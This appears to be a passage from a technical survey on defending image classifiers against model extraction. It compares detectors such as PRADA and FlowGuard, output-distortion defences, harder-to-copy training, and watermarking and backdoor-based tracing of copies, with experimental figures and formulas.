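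Queries spread evenly across classes are a weak sign of copying, because many builders label their whole pool of images first and balance the classes afterwards. When Atli and colleagues sent 100,000 ImageNet photographs to a CIFAR-10 classifier, it labelled few of them "deer" or "horse". As a result, the copy recognised only 79% of horses, compared with 96% for the target. But the provider would have seen an uneven mix of classes, much like an honest customer's.

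### Distances between queries

The best-known early detector is PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published in 2018 alongside their copying experiments. It exploits the regularity of altered images. Moving all 784 pixels of a small digit image by 0.1 puts the new image at a distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the old one, or slightly less if some pixels were already black or white. Many such queries produce a spike at one distance, while distances between ordinary images roughly follow a bell curve. For each account, the program works as follows:

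1. Measure the distance from each new image to the nearest stored image that received the same label.
2. Once there are more than 100 distances, discard any that lie over three standard deviations from the average.
3. Compute the Shapiro-Wilk statistic W, which is close to 1 for a bell curve and lower for other shapes.
4. Raise an alarm if W falls below a threshold.

On a digit classifier, a threshold of 0.96 gave no false alarms and caught one-step gradient alterations after 120 queries, of which the first 100 were natural digits. On traffic signs, a threshold of 0.87 also gave no false alarms but missed one of the copying methods entirely. Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught that method after 440 queries, with false alarms in 0.1% of 50-query blocks. This rate excludes legitimate queries from a car that photographs the same sign 30 times as it approaches. Those pictures are also unusually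 similar to one another and set off many false alarms.

PRADA has two larger weaknesses. Atli and colleagues do not expect it to detect copying of the Knockoff Nets kind, because unaltered public photographs have natural distances between them. It also judges each account separately, and any detector that does so depends on how well the provider knows who its customers are.

### Judging each image by its content

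A filter that examines one image at a time can work without identifying the sender. Atli and colleagues trained such a filter, a pre-trained network with a new final layer, to separate the owner's images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the results on new images, in per cent. The last column shows the percentage of ImageNet photographs the provider would catch by flagging images for low confidence alone, with the threshold set to give 5% false alarms.

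| Target model's task | Caught by the filter | False alarms | Caught by low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 63 | 44 | 13 |
| 200 bird species | 93 | 7 | 39 |
| 5 grades of eye disease | 99 | 1 | 5 |
| 43 traffic signs | 99 | 1 | 77 |
| 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 96 | 4 | 33 |

The filter did almost as well on OpenImages, a photograph collection it had not trained on. It failed on the general object classifier, whose own images look like ImageNet's. The false-alarm rates are also optimistic, because the test assumed that honest customers send only images like those in the original training set. Mistaken uploads, such as a squirrel photo sent to a bird classifier, would raise those rates.

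In *FlowGuard*, Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) propose a filter trained only on legitimate data. They designed it for energy companies' intrusion detection systems, which classify network traffic, but tested it only on CIFAR-10 images with a VGG-16 target, so their evidence applies more directly to small photographs than to network traffic.

FlowGuard's network learns a reversible path from random noise to legitimate images. To check an image x, the program follows the path backwards to a noise point z₀ and computes

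log p(x) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫₀¹ tr(∂f/∂z_t) dt

Here p₀ is the bell-curve density of the noise, f is the velocity at each point z_t on the path, and the integral measures how much the path stretches space. If the path doubles distances in one direction, log p(x) falls by log 2, or about 0.69. The filter blocks images whose score is below a threshold.

The table compares FlowGuard with PRADA and FDINet, a detector that examines the target's internal features. The queries came from MAZE and DisGUIDE, two of the generator methods described earlier. All figures are percentages.

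| Detector | MAZE queries caught | DisGUIDE queries caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowGuard | 96.5 | 100 | 17 |
| FDINet, single account | 54.5 | 100 | 53 |
| PRADA, single account | 84.0 | 83.3 | 0 |
| PRADA, several accounts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A false-alarm rate of 17% is too high for most services. If one query in 1,000 came from a copier, then out of every 100,000 queries, FlowGuard would block about 97 of the copier's 100 and about 17,000 honest ones. A lower threshold would help against DisGUIDE, because almost all of its images scored below the honest ones.

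Schwarzer and colleagues ran each test once, with 200 generated and 200 honest images, and did not try public photographs, which may be harder to catch. They note that density models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs sometimes score house numbers as more likely than those photographs. Both content filters also need the original images or a similar sample. An owner who has lost the originals could train the filters on recent queries, but some of those may have come from someone copying the model.

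### Returning less, or something false

A provider can return only the top label, which usually makes copies worse, though by widely varying amounts. Honest customers then lose the model's confidence scores. A clinic, for example, could no longer use them to identify uncertain scans and send those to a specialist. Rounding the scores to two decimals has little effect on customers, but it barely hinders copying.

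A provider can also distort the probabilities it returns. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared such defences on CIFAR-10 against copies made with generated images. The total change per answer could reach 1, enough to turn (0.90, 0.10) into (0.55, 0.45). Random distortion lowered the copy's accuracy from 87.4% to 84.3%, and distortion computed to mislead its training lowered it to 78.1%. When the copier used only the top label from each answer, accuracy stayed between 84.0% and 84.7% with or without these defences.

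Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, distort the probabilities as much as they can without changing the top label. The owner trains a small stand-in for the copy and estimates, for each class, whether learning that class would make the stand-in agree less with the target. The program then raises the classes that would do the most damage, with a strength of at most

λ = min_j (z_top − z_j − m) / c_j

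Here z_j is the logit of a rival class, c_j is how fast the distortion closes its gap to the top class, and m is a reserve of 0.05. The minimum covers only rivals whose gap is shrinking. Take the cat photograph, with logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, and suppose c is 2 for dog and 5 for truck. The limits are 0.975 for dog and 0.59 for truck, so the program uses 0.59. The probabilities of cat, dog and truck change from 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 to 0.42, 0.18 and 0.40. The answer is still "cat", but a customer would think the picture was almost as likely to show a truck.

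Returning false probabilities lowered the accuracy of CIFAR-10 copies from 81.4% to 51.8% and left the target's accuracy unchanged. A copy trained on top labels alone reached 81.6%, so the defence works only against copiers who train on the probabilities. Returning only labels would protect the model equally well against copiers who ignore the probabilities, without giving honest customers false ones.

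*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes a compromise in which the service gives misleading answers only to unfamiliar images. The harm to honest customers then depends on how often the detector wrongly flags their images. At FlowGuard's false-alarm rate, one in six of their images would get a misleading answer.

### Training a model that is harder to copy

Cheng and colleagues replace the target with three networks of different designs and average their predictions. They train each network to match the target's predictions on the owner's images and to differ from those of a simulated copy on augmented images. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the accuracy of copies made with generated images from 87.4% to 40.7% when the copier received probabilities, and from 84.7% to 71.0% when it received only top labels. The service's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.9% to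 95.5%. But the owner needs the original images and must run three networks for every query.

Khaled, de Magalhães and Nicolescu (2025), in *DivQAT*, build a defence into quantisation, the conversion of a model's weights to low-precision integers. They fine-tune the quantised model with the loss

L = L_CE − α · KL(q‖p)

where L_CE is the cross-entropy with the true labels, q is the quantised model's list of probabilities, p is the original model's, and α sets the balance. The minus sign rewards probabilities that differ from the original's. The table shows accuracy in per cent with ordinary quantisation and then with DivQAT.

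| Task | Owner's model | Copy from public images | Copy from generated images (DFME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5 → 80.0 | 79.6 → 76.5 | 51.3 → 30.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.7 → 57.6 | 41.5 → 34.7 | 14.0 → 4.3 |
| Traffic signs | 92.8 → 93.1 | 49.8 → 48.0 | 65.1 → 35.2 |
| House numbers | 94.2 → 90.7 | 90.8 → 79.0 | 93.4 → 15.9 |

Ullah and Khojasteh suggest that a defence is no better than selling a worse model if it lowers the owner's accuracy as much as the copy's. By this standard, DivQAT fails against copying with public images on CIFAR-10, where the owner's model loses 4.5 points and the copy loses 3.1. The two losses are about equal on CIFAR-100, and DivQAT does well on house numbers. Khaled and colleagues tested only copiers who receive probabilities, and expect less protection if the service returns labels alone.

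### Tracing a copy afterwards

If prevention fails, a watermark may still let the owner show where a copy came from, but ordinary watermarks often disappear in copying. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) explains why with a tiny network. The network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, normally between 0 and 1, and answers "yes" if their sum exceeds 1. As a watermark, it also answers "yes" whenever x₂ is −1. A copier who sends only ordinary inputs learns the rule 0.96x₁ + 1.08x₂ > 1, which is nearly right for those inputs but gives "no" when x₂ is −1.

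Their remedy makes the network use the same internal features for watermarked images and for ordinary images of the chosen class. For each image i, they compute

ℓ_i = −log [ Σ_same exp(−d²/T) / Σ_all exp(−d²/T) ]

where d is the distance from image i's features to another image's, T is a temperature, and "same" covers only images in i's own group, watermarked or ordinary. Suppose T is 1 and the image has one neighbour from its own group at a squared distance of 1. If its only other neighbour, from the opposite group, is at a squared distance of 4, the loss is 0.05. If that neighbour moves in to 1, the loss rises to 0.69. Training pushes this loss *up*, which mixes the groups.

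Jia and colleagues' watermark worked on 65.7% of marked images in copies of a digit classifier, compared with 0.3% for an ordinary watermark. On CIFAR-10 the rates were 18.7% and 7.8%. All these figures subtract the rate for an unmarked model. Jia and colleagues calculate that even 18.7% is enough to claim ownership at 95% confidence with just under 100 queries. Their watermarks reduced accuracy by 0.81 percentage points on average. But the CIFAR-10 rate had a standard deviation of 12.3 points, so some copies would be much harder to identify. The copies were also trained on the owner's images. Unrelated photographs might not activate the shared features as strongly, although most of Yu and colleagues' simpler watermarks survived copying with ImageNet photographs.

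Entanglement has to happen during the original training. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *HoneypotNet*, instead replace the final layer of a finished model, so that its ordinary answers plant a backdoor in any copy. They repeat three steps 30 times:

1. Label pictures from a set of 5,000 web images with the new layer, and train a small "shadow" copy on the answers.
2. Adjust a square patch until the shadow copy assigns images that carry it to a chosen class.
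3. Adjust the new layer so that it also favours that class when the patch is present, while keeping its ordinary answers close to the old ones.

After 30,000 ImageNet queries, the patch made copies choose the intended class for 57.0% to 92.4% of images across four tasks and five copying methods, even though the copier never sees the patch. The range was 78.6% to 92.4% for the method that used only top labels. The defence marks stolen copies but does not prevent theft, since the copies remained about as accurate as copies of an undefended model.

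The patch is a kind of adversarial example, and Wang and colleagues rely on such examples transferring between models. Dishonest ownership claims rely on the same transfer, so the same safeguards are needed here. The owner can also use the patch to make a copy fail on demand, which could harm people who use the copy without knowing its origin.

### Ordinary photographs and honest use

Some models are already hard to copy well, such as Atli and colleagues' bird classifier when it returned only top labels. Training a generator from scratch can take millions of queries, which is expensive and easy to notice.

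These obstacles matter less to a copier with plenty of suitable photographs. The general object classifier was the most vulnerable, because it was easy to copy from probabilities and the filter could barely distinguish the copier's photographs from those of honest users. The eye-disease classifier was much safer, because its copy was poor and the filter caught nearly all the ImageNet photographs. The traffic-sign classifier was easy to copy with ImageNet photographs. Those were easy to detect, but a collection of road-sign photographs would look like normal use.

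Atli and colleagues conclude that no content filter can work once the copier's images resemble the original training images. They add that large upfront charges or strict query limits would slow copying but also burden honest customers. For example, a museum cataloguing 100,000 photographs sends as many images as the copier in their study did.

Limiting each customer to a small number of queries and returning only the top label gives useful protection to specialised models with many similar classes and few public images. The provider of a general classifier should assume that a patient customer can copy it. Before switching on a filter, any provider can test it on past queries from trusted customers to measure the false-alarm rate on its own service rather than on a benchmark.
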